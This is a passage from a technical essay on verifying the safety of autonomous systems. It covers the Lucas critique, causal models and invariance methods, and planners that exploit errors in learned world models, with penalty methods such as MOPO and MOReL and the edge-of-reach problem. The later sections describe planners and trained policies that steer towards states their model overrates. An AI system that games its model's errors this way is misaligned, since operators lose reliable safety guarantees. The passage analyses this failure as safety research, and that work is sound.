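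Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a further weakness in the usual tests, which assume that the random errors in an equation stay the same size. A change of policy can alter the size of those errors as well as the equation's coefficients. Lubik and Surico simulated a shift like the one in American monetary policy around 1980, when the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation. Each of the 20,000 runs had 82 quarters of data before the shift and 61 after. The table shows how often the super exogeneity test detected the shift. Chance alone would have produced a detection in 5% of runs.

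| Equation | Standard test | Test corrected for changing errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 2% | 11% |
| **Inflation** | 9% | 46% |

The shift that the standard test missed reduced the standard deviation of inflation by two-thirds and its persistence from one quarter to the next by more than half.

Lubik and Surico then examined American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard stability test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, but the corrected test found breaks in both, which they dated to 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, soon after the Federal Reserve changed its policy. That fits the critique, although a stability test can't show that policy caused the breaks. The simulations make the earlier negative results much less persuasive, but they can't show how much the critique matters in reality, because Lubik and Surico built them from a model in which it holds.

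### Modest changes of policy

Even if the critique is right, some policy changes may be too small or too brief to alter what people expect. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) models people who can't observe the current policy regime and have to infer it from the growth of the money supply. In the paper's main simulation, money grows by about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in the other. The economy starts in the 3% regime, and a policy adviser forecasts with a simple linear model that assumes this regime will continue.

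Leeper and Zha divide the effect of an intervention into a direct effect, which the adviser's model forecasts, and an expectations effect, which arises when people begin to believe that the regime has changed. The table shows both effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

| Intervention | Direct effect | Expectations effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small monthly increases for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
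| The same total within four months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Monthly increases half as large, for four years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Small monthly increases for four years, with similar regimes (6.4% and 9.4%) | 3.32 | −0.06 |

In the first case, the adviser would forecast that output ends up nearly 4% higher, when it would end up about where it started. Making the same increases over four months leaves the forecast much less wrong in the long run, because people soon go back to believing that the old regime is in place. During those four months, however, they are almost certain that the regime has changed, so the forecast is unreliable.

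Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effect stays well below two standard deviations. Many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this measure, yet large enough to matter for its decisions. The measure can raise false alarms, as in the last row, where the direct effect is large but expectations hardly move. It can also miss real problems if people were already unsure which regime they were in.

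A central bank has to apply the measure to its whole planned course of policy. Each monthly increase in the first row is two-thirds of a standard deviation and would count as modest on its own, but 48 of them convince people that policy has changed. Lucas had raised a similar objection in 1976 to advisers who looked only a few quarters ahead, because slow changes in behaviour still count. Behaviour can also change immediately. If the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people keep up most of their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend rises at once.

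### Tastes and technology

The standard answer to the critique is to model what policy supposedly can't change, mainly people's tastes and the available technology, and to derive behaviour from these. Economists call the numbers that describe them deep parameters. In the bread example, γ and t are deep and s depends on policy. Lucas expected γ to be reasonably stable over time and between similarly developed countries, and saw no reason for t to vary systematically with policies that affect demand. An economist who knows both can calculate the trade-off under an untried policy. If that policy made s equal to 4, for instance, the response would be 0.2.

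The calculation also requires people to understand the new policy. Lucas therefore thought that economists could forecast the effects of well-understood rules but not of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and that a government would have to explain its policies to citizens if it wanted to predict how they would respond.

Deep parameters may not be stable either. Estrella and Fuhrer, in *Are 'Deep' Parameters Stable?*, tested models used for monetary policy across changes of regime. Some models that assume forward-looking, optimizing people were less stable than models based only on past data, and fitted less well. Tastes or technology may have changed, but a parameter can also appear to drift when the model is wrong about something else. Either way, a government can't rely on the old estimates when choosing a new policy.

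Some supposedly deep parameters actually describe behaviour. In Lubik and Surico's model, every firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in each period. A firm that loses little by leaving its price alone at 2% inflation would lose a lot at 20%, so the chance of a price change should rise with inflation and therefore depend on policy. A modeller can instead assume a fixed cost of changing a price, but then has to show that this cost is stable. Lubik and Surico suspect that such models remain open to the critique, because the models usually take the central bank's rule as given instead of modelling how the bank chooses it.

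In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Leeper described two unhelpful reactions to the Lucas critique. Some economists concluded that policy analysis was impossible, and others concluded that models built from individual decisions now allowed them to fine-tune the economy. Leeper would rather ask which parts of a model one can still trust after an unexpected intervention, and he thought that economists had done little work on this question. Causal models provide a way to state it in general form.

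## Causal models that hold under a system's own interventions

A causal model describes how some variables affect others, so it can predict what happens when somebody sets one of them from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for such interventions. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x, whereas P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x. A verifier for a system that acts needs the first distribution, because the system will choose its actions for its own reasons, but records of past behaviour give only the second.

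### A dangerous manoeuvre that looks safe

Suppose human drivers test the fleet's cars before the launch. For each chance to overtake, a log records whether the driver overtook and whether anyone then had to brake hard. It doesn't record whether the road was wet, though the road was wet half the time.

| | Chances at which drivers overtook | Hard braking after overtaking | Hard braking after staying in lane |
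|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry road** | 90% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| **Wet road** | 10% | 9% | 3% |

Overtaking is more dangerous than staying on both dry and wet roads, but it looks safer in the log because drivers mostly overtook when the road was dry. Hard braking follows 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.35% of overtakings, which meets a limit of 2%, and 2.71% of decisions to stay. If the fleet's software overtakes at every chance, half of its overtakings will be on wet roads, and the rate of hard braking will be 4.75%. If it never overtakes, the rate will be 1.55%.

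Wetness is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. If x is the action, y the outcome and z the confounder, the two quantities are

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z),

where each sum runs over the values of z. Collecting more records would only make the misleading 1.35% more precise. Reweighting them by likelihood ratios would not help either, since the correct weights depend on how often drivers overtook in each kind of weather, and nobody logged that.

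### Mechanisms that stay the same

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write it as

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ),

where Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, also called its parents, and Nᵢ is independent random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. In the example, one equation determines wetness, another makes overtaking depend on wetness, and a third makes hard braking depend on both. The fleet's software replaces the second equation, and the calculation of 4.75% assumes that the other two stay as they were.

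Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, trace that assumption to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, whose 1944 work is a source for the term "autonomy". Structural equations are autonomous if replacing one of them leaves all the others unchanged. Pearl calls this property modularity. Lucas argued, in effect, that the equations for spending and investment were not autonomous, because they changed when the government replaced its policy equation.

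With a causal model, a safety guarantee can take the form

P(safe | do(i)) ≥ 1 − d for every intervention i in a stated set I.

The set can include both the system's policies and changes in its surroundings. Suppose the cars can detect a wet road and overtake only on dry ones. If the road is wet a share w of the time, hard braking occurs at

0.5% · (1 − w) + 3% · w = 0.5% + 2.5% · w

of chances, which is at most 2% as long as w is no more than 0.6. The operator can therefore guarantee d = 0.02 for this policy in any weather up to 60% wet, even though it was wet only half of the time during the tests. The policy of always overtaking has to stay out of the set.

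*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to planning when a system can observe its situation only in part. It represents each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model. The planner can then evaluate a policy under specified shifts, or track the probability that each shift has occurred as it acts.

### Invariant causal prediction

A modeller who doesn't know the equations can look for them in data from several environments, such as different motorways or experiments. Peters and colleagues use the fact that the distribution of an outcome Y, given all its direct causes, is the same in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself. Their method has three steps:

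1. For every possible set S of predictors, test whether the relation between S and Y is the same in all environments. Each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α.
2. Keep only the variables that appear in every set that passed.
3. To get a confidence interval for a variable's effect, take the union of its intervals from all the sets that passed.

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate how hard cars brake (Y) from how suddenly the traffic ahead slows (X₁) and how hot the brakes are afterwards (X₂). In suitable units, Y is X₁ plus noise with a variance of 10, and X₂ is Y plus noise with a variance of 1. The variance of X₁ is 10 on one motorway and 20 on another.

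| Predictors | First motorway | Second motorway | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of Y is 20 | variance of Y is 30 | no |
| X₁ | 1.00 · X₁ | 1.00 · X₁ | yes |
| X₂ | 0.95 · X₂ | 0.97 · X₂ | no, with enough data |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 · X₁ + 0.91 · X₂ | 0.09 · X₁ + 0.91 · X₂ | yes |

Two sets of variables pass, and only X₁, the true cause, is in both. Ordinary training would select the model with X₁ and X₂, because its average squared error is 0.9, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. But if engineers install a cooling system that holds X₂ at zero, the larger model's error on the first motorway rises to 18, while the causal model's error stays at 10.

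The set of true causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, any variable common to all the passing sets must be a true cause. So the method returns a false cause with probability at most α.

This is weaker than what a safety guarantee needs, because the method may miss some causes, and predictions from an incomplete set of causes may not be invariant. With data from only one environment, it identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues prove that it finds every cause in linear models with Gaussian noise if, for example, each variable other than Y is changed on its own in some experiment, but few operators can run that many experiments on a motorway.

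The method did well in a test on yeast. The data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The researchers hid part of the deletion data and predicted which genes affected which others. Of the eight predictions they could check, six (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. Four other methods each got only one or two of their top eight right. Eight predictions is a small sample, though, and only 9 of 21 were correct when the model didn't have to fit as well.

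### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of variables makes little sense for images, where the variables are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of a classifier that learns to recognize cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on pictures of cows on a beach. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns a representation Φ of the input together with a classifier w that uses it. It minimizes

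Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. If green backgrounds go with cows 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, the best use of the background differs between the two, so Φ should leave it out. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty,

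λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1,

which is zero when a small change to w would not reduce the loss in that environment.

One test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour would be right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, while one that uses only shape would be right 75% of the time in both. In simulations with linear equations, the paper's method, IRM, was usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ordinary training at recovering the causal weights.

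*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM theoretically on data where some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on varying features, and some predictor that uses only varying features has a lower training loss than the right one. An image can have thousands of varying features, so a fleet operator with data from a dozen motorways may have too few environments.

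IRM's failures are worse in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly optimal by IRM's measure and nearly identical to the right one on the training data. In environments far enough from those seen in training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and it is almost always wrong where the varying correlations are reversed. Tests on data from the training environments would not reveal this. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even with unlimited data, and can do worse than ordinary training.

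Benchmarks agree with the theory. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that most current methods, including IRM, perform about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring distribution shifts. (The paper's own method did somewhat better on almost all of the data sets.)

Recent work mostly makes the conditions for success more explicit. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that invariant risk minimization (IRM) recovers the causal features if the training environments are diverse enough to span the relevant interventions. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) proves an error bound for outcomes generated under new interventions, but the bound assumes causal invariance and overlap (the data already include the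 actions in question). IRM also requires data sorted into environments, and *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that environments inferred by clustering may not match the real ones.

*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) examines another method for enforcing invariance, which seeks a single encoding of the data that is optimal in every training environment. It finds that an encoding can meet this condition without having a stable relation to the label.

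*Against All Likelihood* (2026) states the principle in terms of "admissible" transformations, each of which produces one training environment. For a safety guarantee, someone has to decide which transformations are admissible, and that amounts to writing down the set I.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Causal structure may be hard to find in records, but a capable AI agent may already have learned it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned this structure. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an online explanation of the proof, gives the intuition that an agent that reliably achieves a result despite disturbances must take account of the causes of that result, the causes of those causes, and so on.

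In the theorem, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is an intervention that changes each of the environment's variables by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value. A random mixture of such interventions also counts as a shift. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret is at most δ under every such shift, then for almost all tasks an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences the utility, and its errors shrink to zero as δ does.

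The proof relies on finding the point at which the system changes its decision. Suppose a system that can't see the road decides whether to issue an ice warning, and ice forms only in frost. The penalty is 9 for missing a patch of ice and 1 for a false warning, so the best policy is to warn when the probability of ice exceeds 10%. An experimenter tells the system that frost will occur with probability q, whatever the season. If the system starts to warn at q = 0.25, then P(ice | do(frost)) must be 0.1/0.25 = 40%. If ice did not depend on frost, changing q would not affect the system's decisions.

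The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the utility. The second assumption excludes most robots and all of the fleet's driving. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an automated car that changes lane occupancy, which then changes traffic flow and other drivers' behaviour. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the theorem without the second assumption.

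Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new environments with new goals. An agent pursues sequences of up to n subgoals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P in the environment to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. For a probability of 0.1%, the margin is 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned how likely rare accidents are. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model.

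Richens and colleagues suggest extracting these models from capable agents for use in safety checks. Their algorithm worked in simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, even for agents that failed completely at some goals. But the result assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and that the environment's probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover drivers who adapt. It also leaves some causal questions open, because an agent can reach every goal without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other. Adapting to new environments requires that knowledge.

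The 2024 theorem is hard to use in a safety case mainly because it assumes that the agent does well under every intervention on every variable. Knowing this would already be a very strong guarantee, and an operator can't test it in deployment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. They also note that training can't produce a robust agent if the training data don't determine the causal structure, and that some shifts, such as a change in which cases enter the data, are not naturally described as interventions.

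### Where a guarantee over interventions fails

The overtaking guarantee holds only for the interventions in its set, and it is easy to leave that set without noticing. The tests covered one car overtaking at a time, which is a different intervention from every car in the fleet overtaking. When 500 cars overtake whenever they can on a dry road, the outer lane fills up, and the 0.5% rate of hard braking may no longer apply.

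An omitted variable can make the guarantee false even inside the set. Drivers passed up 10% of their chances to overtake on dry roads. Suppose they did so exactly when a vehicle was joining from a slip road, and that overtaking at those moments would cause hard braking 15% of the time. The true rate for overtaking at every dry chance is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 1.95%. If the road is wet half of the time, overtaking only on dry roads leads to hard braking at about 2.5% of all chances, above the 2% limit. Recording the weather didn't remove this confounder, and no calculation on the log can rule out others, so the operator needs an experiment in which the cars overtake at random, at least in a simulator or on a closed track.

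People's responses are harder to handle because they change the equations themselves. Many methods for finding causal structure assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. Richens and Everitt note that this is equivalent to assuming no agents helped produce the data. Drivers are agents in this sense, since they would drive differently if they knew the consequences had changed.

The modeller can add an equation for the drivers' behaviour. In the earlier forecasting example, the average gap behind a fleet car depended on the gap that the car forecast. If the operator learns that equation from trials with different forecasts, a verifier can calculate before the launch that retraining will settle at a gap of 15 metres. The operator can then limit the cars to 54 km/h, which is safe with that gap. This solves the problem if the equation still holds at the new speed.

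It may not hold, because speed is a new intervention. A gap of 15 metres at 90 km/h fits two different rules. Drivers may keep 15 metres at any speed, or they may stay 0.6 seconds behind. Under the second rule no speed is safe, because a driver who takes a second to react always covers more than the gap before braking. Data from a single speed can't distinguish the two rules, whereas a trial at a second speed could. Invariant causal prediction could then test whether the gap depends on speed and forecast in the same way on several motorways, as long as the loop from the gap back to the forecast runs through time. (Peters and colleagues' method doesn't allow feedback loops that include the outcome within a single period.)

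Adding a mechanism therefore works when people respond to something the operator can vary and measure, and when that response is stable over the whole range the system may use. When people respond to the policy as a whole, the added mechanism is unstable too. If drivers learn that fleet cars slow down when followed closely, some may follow closely on purpose to make the fleet cars change lanes, and the equation for the gap changes again. Adding an equation for how drivers learn would help only if that equation were stable, and each new level usually has less data.

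The alternative is to allow for a range of driver responses instead of predicting one. If the road is wet half the time and the test log omitted nothing, overtaking only on dry roads stays within the 2% limit until hard braking follows 1% of overtakings, twice the rate in the tests. The operator can monitor that rate without a theory of how drivers behave. Telling 1% from 0.5% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 overtakings, or three or four per car. For crashes that occur once in a million overtakings, detecting a doubling would take about eight million overtakings, or 16,000 per car.

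## Planners that exploit errors in a world model

By monitoring the hard-braking rate, the operator would discover a world model's errors only after the cars had acted on them, and a planner can steer the cars towards those errors. A planner simulates many possible plans in the model and carries out the one with the highest score. Some plans score well only because the model is too optimistic about them, so picking the top score favours plans that the model overrates. This problem is known as model exploitation.

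A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one that its world model overestimates, even if the model's errors average out over all plans. Suppose 100 plans each have a true value of 10, and the model's estimates are off by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 15, but the chosen plan will be worth 10. If the planner searches 10,000 such plans, the highest estimate will rise to nearly 18, while the true value stays at 10.

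*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is fast and safe, because the training data include none of the forklifts that drive there.

### Why a low error rate gives little assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of the first n steps. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least

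(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is only 0.37. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Raising it to 0.99 would require an ε of about 0.00001. The real probability may be much higher than the bound, since many model errors do no harm, but the proof doesn't show that.

The bound also requires ε to hold on the steps the policy itself takes, but operators usually measure ε on past data. Suppose the fleet's model is wrong about 10 of the 10,000 decisions in the test drivers' log. All ten are moves into a short gap between two lorries, which the drivers rarely tried. The model predicts that such moves are safe and save time. A planner that makes such a move once every 50 decisions has an error rate of 2% instead of 0.1%. Over 100 steps, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.13.

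The model's own confidence may give no warning, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations.

### Can a planner avoid exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

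J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

The paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy, unless the model ranks the policies exactly as reality does or one of the two rates them all equally. If some small change improves a policy in the model and makes it worse in reality, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. Ruling this out everywhere would require every improvement in the model to be an improvement in reality, and the two rankings would then be identical. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. (The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.)

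This sounds worse than it is, because the definition counts even a tiny disagreement. The paper therefore also asks when the model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than a tolerance t. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities are off by at most d for any state and action, a planning horizon below

√(t/d)

is short enough. With t = 0.1 and d = 0.001, that is 10 steps. A horizon of 1,000 steps would need a d of one in ten million, and it would have to hold even for actions that nobody has ever tried.

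Short horizons seem to help in practice. The planner in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. On a simulated pendulum task, its predicted and actual returns differed little.

### Penalising uncertainty

Other methods accept that the model has errors and make the planner avoid the places where they are likely. They come from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of records without any new trials. The best known is MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe. It has four steps:

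1. Train several neural networks on the records, independently of one another. Each takes a state s and an action a, and predicts the next state and the reward as a normal distribution.
2. Calculate u(s, a), an estimate of the model's error. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.
3. Replace the reward r with r − λu, where λ sets the size of the penalty.
4. Train a policy to maximise the penalised reward in short simulated runs that start from recorded states.

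Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 14 with a total uncertainty of 6, and another has a predicted return of 10 with a total uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the first scores 14 − 6 = 8 and the second scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the planner picks the second. With λ below about 0.73, it would pick the first.

The justification is a proof that the penalised return is never higher than the true return. Let V(s) be the return that a policy would really earn from state s onwards. Let G(s, a) be the average V of the next state according to the model, minus the average V of the next state in reality. Then

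J_model(π) − J_true(π) = γ · (expected discounted sum of G along the simulated path),

where γ is the factor by which each step's reward counts for less than the one before. To see why, imagine running the policy in the model for k steps and in the real world after that. If k is zero, this gives the true return, and if k is very large, it gives the model's return. Each increase of k by one changes the result by one term of the sum.

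Nobody can calculate G, because it depends on the real world. But if rewards never exceed r_max in size, V is at most c = r_max/(1 − γ), and G is at most c times the distance between the model's prediction and the truth. If u is at least as large as that distance for every state and action, it follows that

J_true(π) ≥ expected discounted sum of (r − λu) along the simulated path, with λ = γc.

This sum runs over the states that the new policy visits in the model, unlike an ε measured on past data. The operator can calculate the sum before launch.

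A second result is that the trained policy's true return is at least J_true(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π, where U(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along π's simulated path. The factor is 2 because the model may underestimate π's return by as much as λU(π), and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). U should be small for the policy that produced the records, so the trained policy should do at least about as well as that policy.

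The argument also works for safety specifications. Suppose a violation ends the run with a penalty of 1, and nothing else is penalized. If u bounds the error in the model's probabilities at each step, the real chance of a violation is at most the chance the model predicts plus a margin equal to the expected sum of u. For 1,000 steps with a u of one in a million, the margin is 0.001. Ten more steps with a u of 0.001 raise it to 0.011, so avoiding those ten steps makes the planner's margin eleven times smaller.

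This depends on u being large enough everywhere, including where there are no data. Yu and colleagues admit that their estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". They also tune λ rather than use the value in the proof, which is often impractically large. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, λ is 99, so a u of just 0.01 cancels nearly all of even the largest reward.

Kidambi and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. If the networks' predictions for a state and action differ by more than the threshold, the method treats that combination as unknown, and any simulated run that reaches it ends with a large negative reward. In the example, if 3 of the first plan's 6 units of uncertainty came from a single step and the threshold were 2, the plan would fail at that step, whatever reward was predicted for later steps. Yu and colleagues argue that a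 gradual penalty is better because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. This can be a drawback for safety, because a large enough predicted reward outweighs any finite penalty but cannot override a hard limit on the states a system may enter. Researchers still use the threshold approach, for example in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

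### Benchmark results

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark with recorded data from simulated robots that run or hop. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. Over 12 data sets, MOPO averaged 37, compared with 24 for the same kind of planning without a penalty and 25 for copying the recorded behaviour. The penalty helped on all but one data set, which had partly expert data from a hopping robot. On that data set, MOPO scored 24 and copying scored 112.

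MOPO can also outperform the behavior in its training data. Given data from a robot that had learned to run, and a new reward for jumping while running, it achieved more than twice the return of the best recorded run.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists results on a newer version of the 12 data sets, where MOPO averages 70 and MOBILE, a later penalty method, averages 80. Both penalty methods do much better than copying the behaviour they learned from, which averages 36.

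*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests on a simulated ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the reward the model predicted and the reward the policy earned in a physics simulator, and it also lowered the predicted reward for the task.

### How well uncertainty estimates track real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several versions of u with the model's actual errors. In one test, they trained models on one data set and measured the models' errors on data that other policies had collected. In another, they trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' simulated runs in the true simulator, one step at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between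 u and the error, where 1 means u puts the errors in exactly the right order.

| Estimate of error | HalfCheetah: other policies' data | HalfCheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: other policies' data | Hopper: exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO)** | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| **Largest disagreement between networks (MOReL)** | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
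| **Standard deviation of the whole ensemble** | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, all three estimates were much less reliable for the exploiting policies, where the penalty matters most. They remained reliable on Hopper. Lu and colleagues also found that good estimates track the model's error more closely than they track distance from the data. They can therefore be low far from any recorded data, which is useful when the model does generalise.

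If u ranks errors correctly, it can steer a planner towards safer plans, but the proof also requires u to be large enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published model of the ANYmal D robot that penalises disagreement among five predictors. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of actual outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

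This is partly because the five predictors share most of their network, which limits how much they can disagree. The software also gives all five the same average prediction as input for the next step, so their differences don't build up as errors do. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. A larger λ can correct an estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but here the factor grows with the length of the simulation. The test covered one robot with one gait.

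In a follow-up, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh trained policies inside different versions of the model and tested them in a separate physics simulation. Eighteen versions were trained further on data from that simulation, and all of them predicted it better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of the 18 produced policies that failed to walk, while policies trained in the original walked. Lower prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to plan in.

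### When the model is perfect

If penalties work by keeping the planner away from model errors, a model without errors should need no penalty. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which makes the uncertainty, and therefore the penalty, zero for every method of this kind. The table shows scores on three D4RL data sets collected by moderately good policies. RAVL is the researchers' own method.

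| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah** | 75 | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| **Hopper** | 107 | 17 | 91 | 102 |
| **Walker2d** | 88 | 7 | 86 | 101 |

The collapse on Hopper and Walker2d comes from the short simulated runs. These methods learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, by repeatedly setting

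Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Some states are so far from the records that a run can reach them only on its last step. Such a state appears in the formula as s′ but never as s, so the method uses its value and never corrects it. If the value happens to be too high, the error spreads to earlier states, and the policy learns to head for the edge. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem. In a simple test environment, the policy ended up ignoring the reward and moving towards an arbitrary edge state. Correcting the values of just 0.4% of the states it visited solved the problem.

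RAVL trains several estimates of Q and uses the lowest, which keeps the estimated values of edge states low. It applies no penalty for model uncertainty, and with learned models it averaged 77 on the standard benchmark, close to MOBILE's 80.

The edge states tend to be far from the data, where the networks also disagree most, so Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties had been solving this problem by accident. The high D4RL scores are therefore weak evidence that penalties protect against model errors. The scores don't show that penalties fail to protect against them either, because the learned models for these robots are already very accurate, and Sims and colleagues expect model errors to matter more elsewhere. The proof for MOPO is still correct, but it assumes full-length simulations, and the software cuts them short.

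### Repairing the model

Avoiding regions where the model may be wrong limits what a system can do, so some researchers try to correct the model instead. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a model that predicts several steps at once scored 44% higher on the D4RL benchmark than models that predict one step at a time, whose errors build up.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses human judgement to correct a world model. A person sees two simulated runs and says which is more realistic, and the method then adjusts the model to assign that run a higher probability. The person must judge realism rather than success. In a maze, for example, a run that passes through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so someone judging success might prefer it and reinforce the model's error. RENEW mostly shows runs that start where an ensemble of models disagrees.

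With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions in 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the runs started at random places. A program that knew the true rules replaced the human judges. Training a model entirely from comparisons took about a million of them to match 1,000 ordinary observations.

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, an accuracy of 97.2% per step still gives only 57% over 20 steps, and even that figure assumes the planner encounters errors no more often than average. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but those measurements don't show how often a planner would find the remaining errors. Choosing runs by how much the models disagree also tends to miss errors that all the models share.

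### Costs and limits

A penalty keeps the system close to what the records contain, much as a cap on likelihood ratios does. Fleet operators usually want this, but the penalty also discourages good new behaviour, such as braking earlier and more gently than any test driver did, which could perhaps prevent some rear-end collisions. Narrow records also make it harder to learn a good model. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is why MOPO did badly on data from a single mediocre policy. On one such data set it scored 18, while a method that used no world model and stayed close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.

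The penalty also depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate u. If u had been 4 instead of 6 for the first plan, the planner would have valued that plan at 10 and chosen it over the safer one. Training on the same records can give every network the same mistake. In the earlier overtaking example, where the log left out the weather, every network would learn a hard-braking rate of about 1.35% instead of the 4.75% that results from always overtaking. Their disagreement would be close to zero, and more data would shrink it further.

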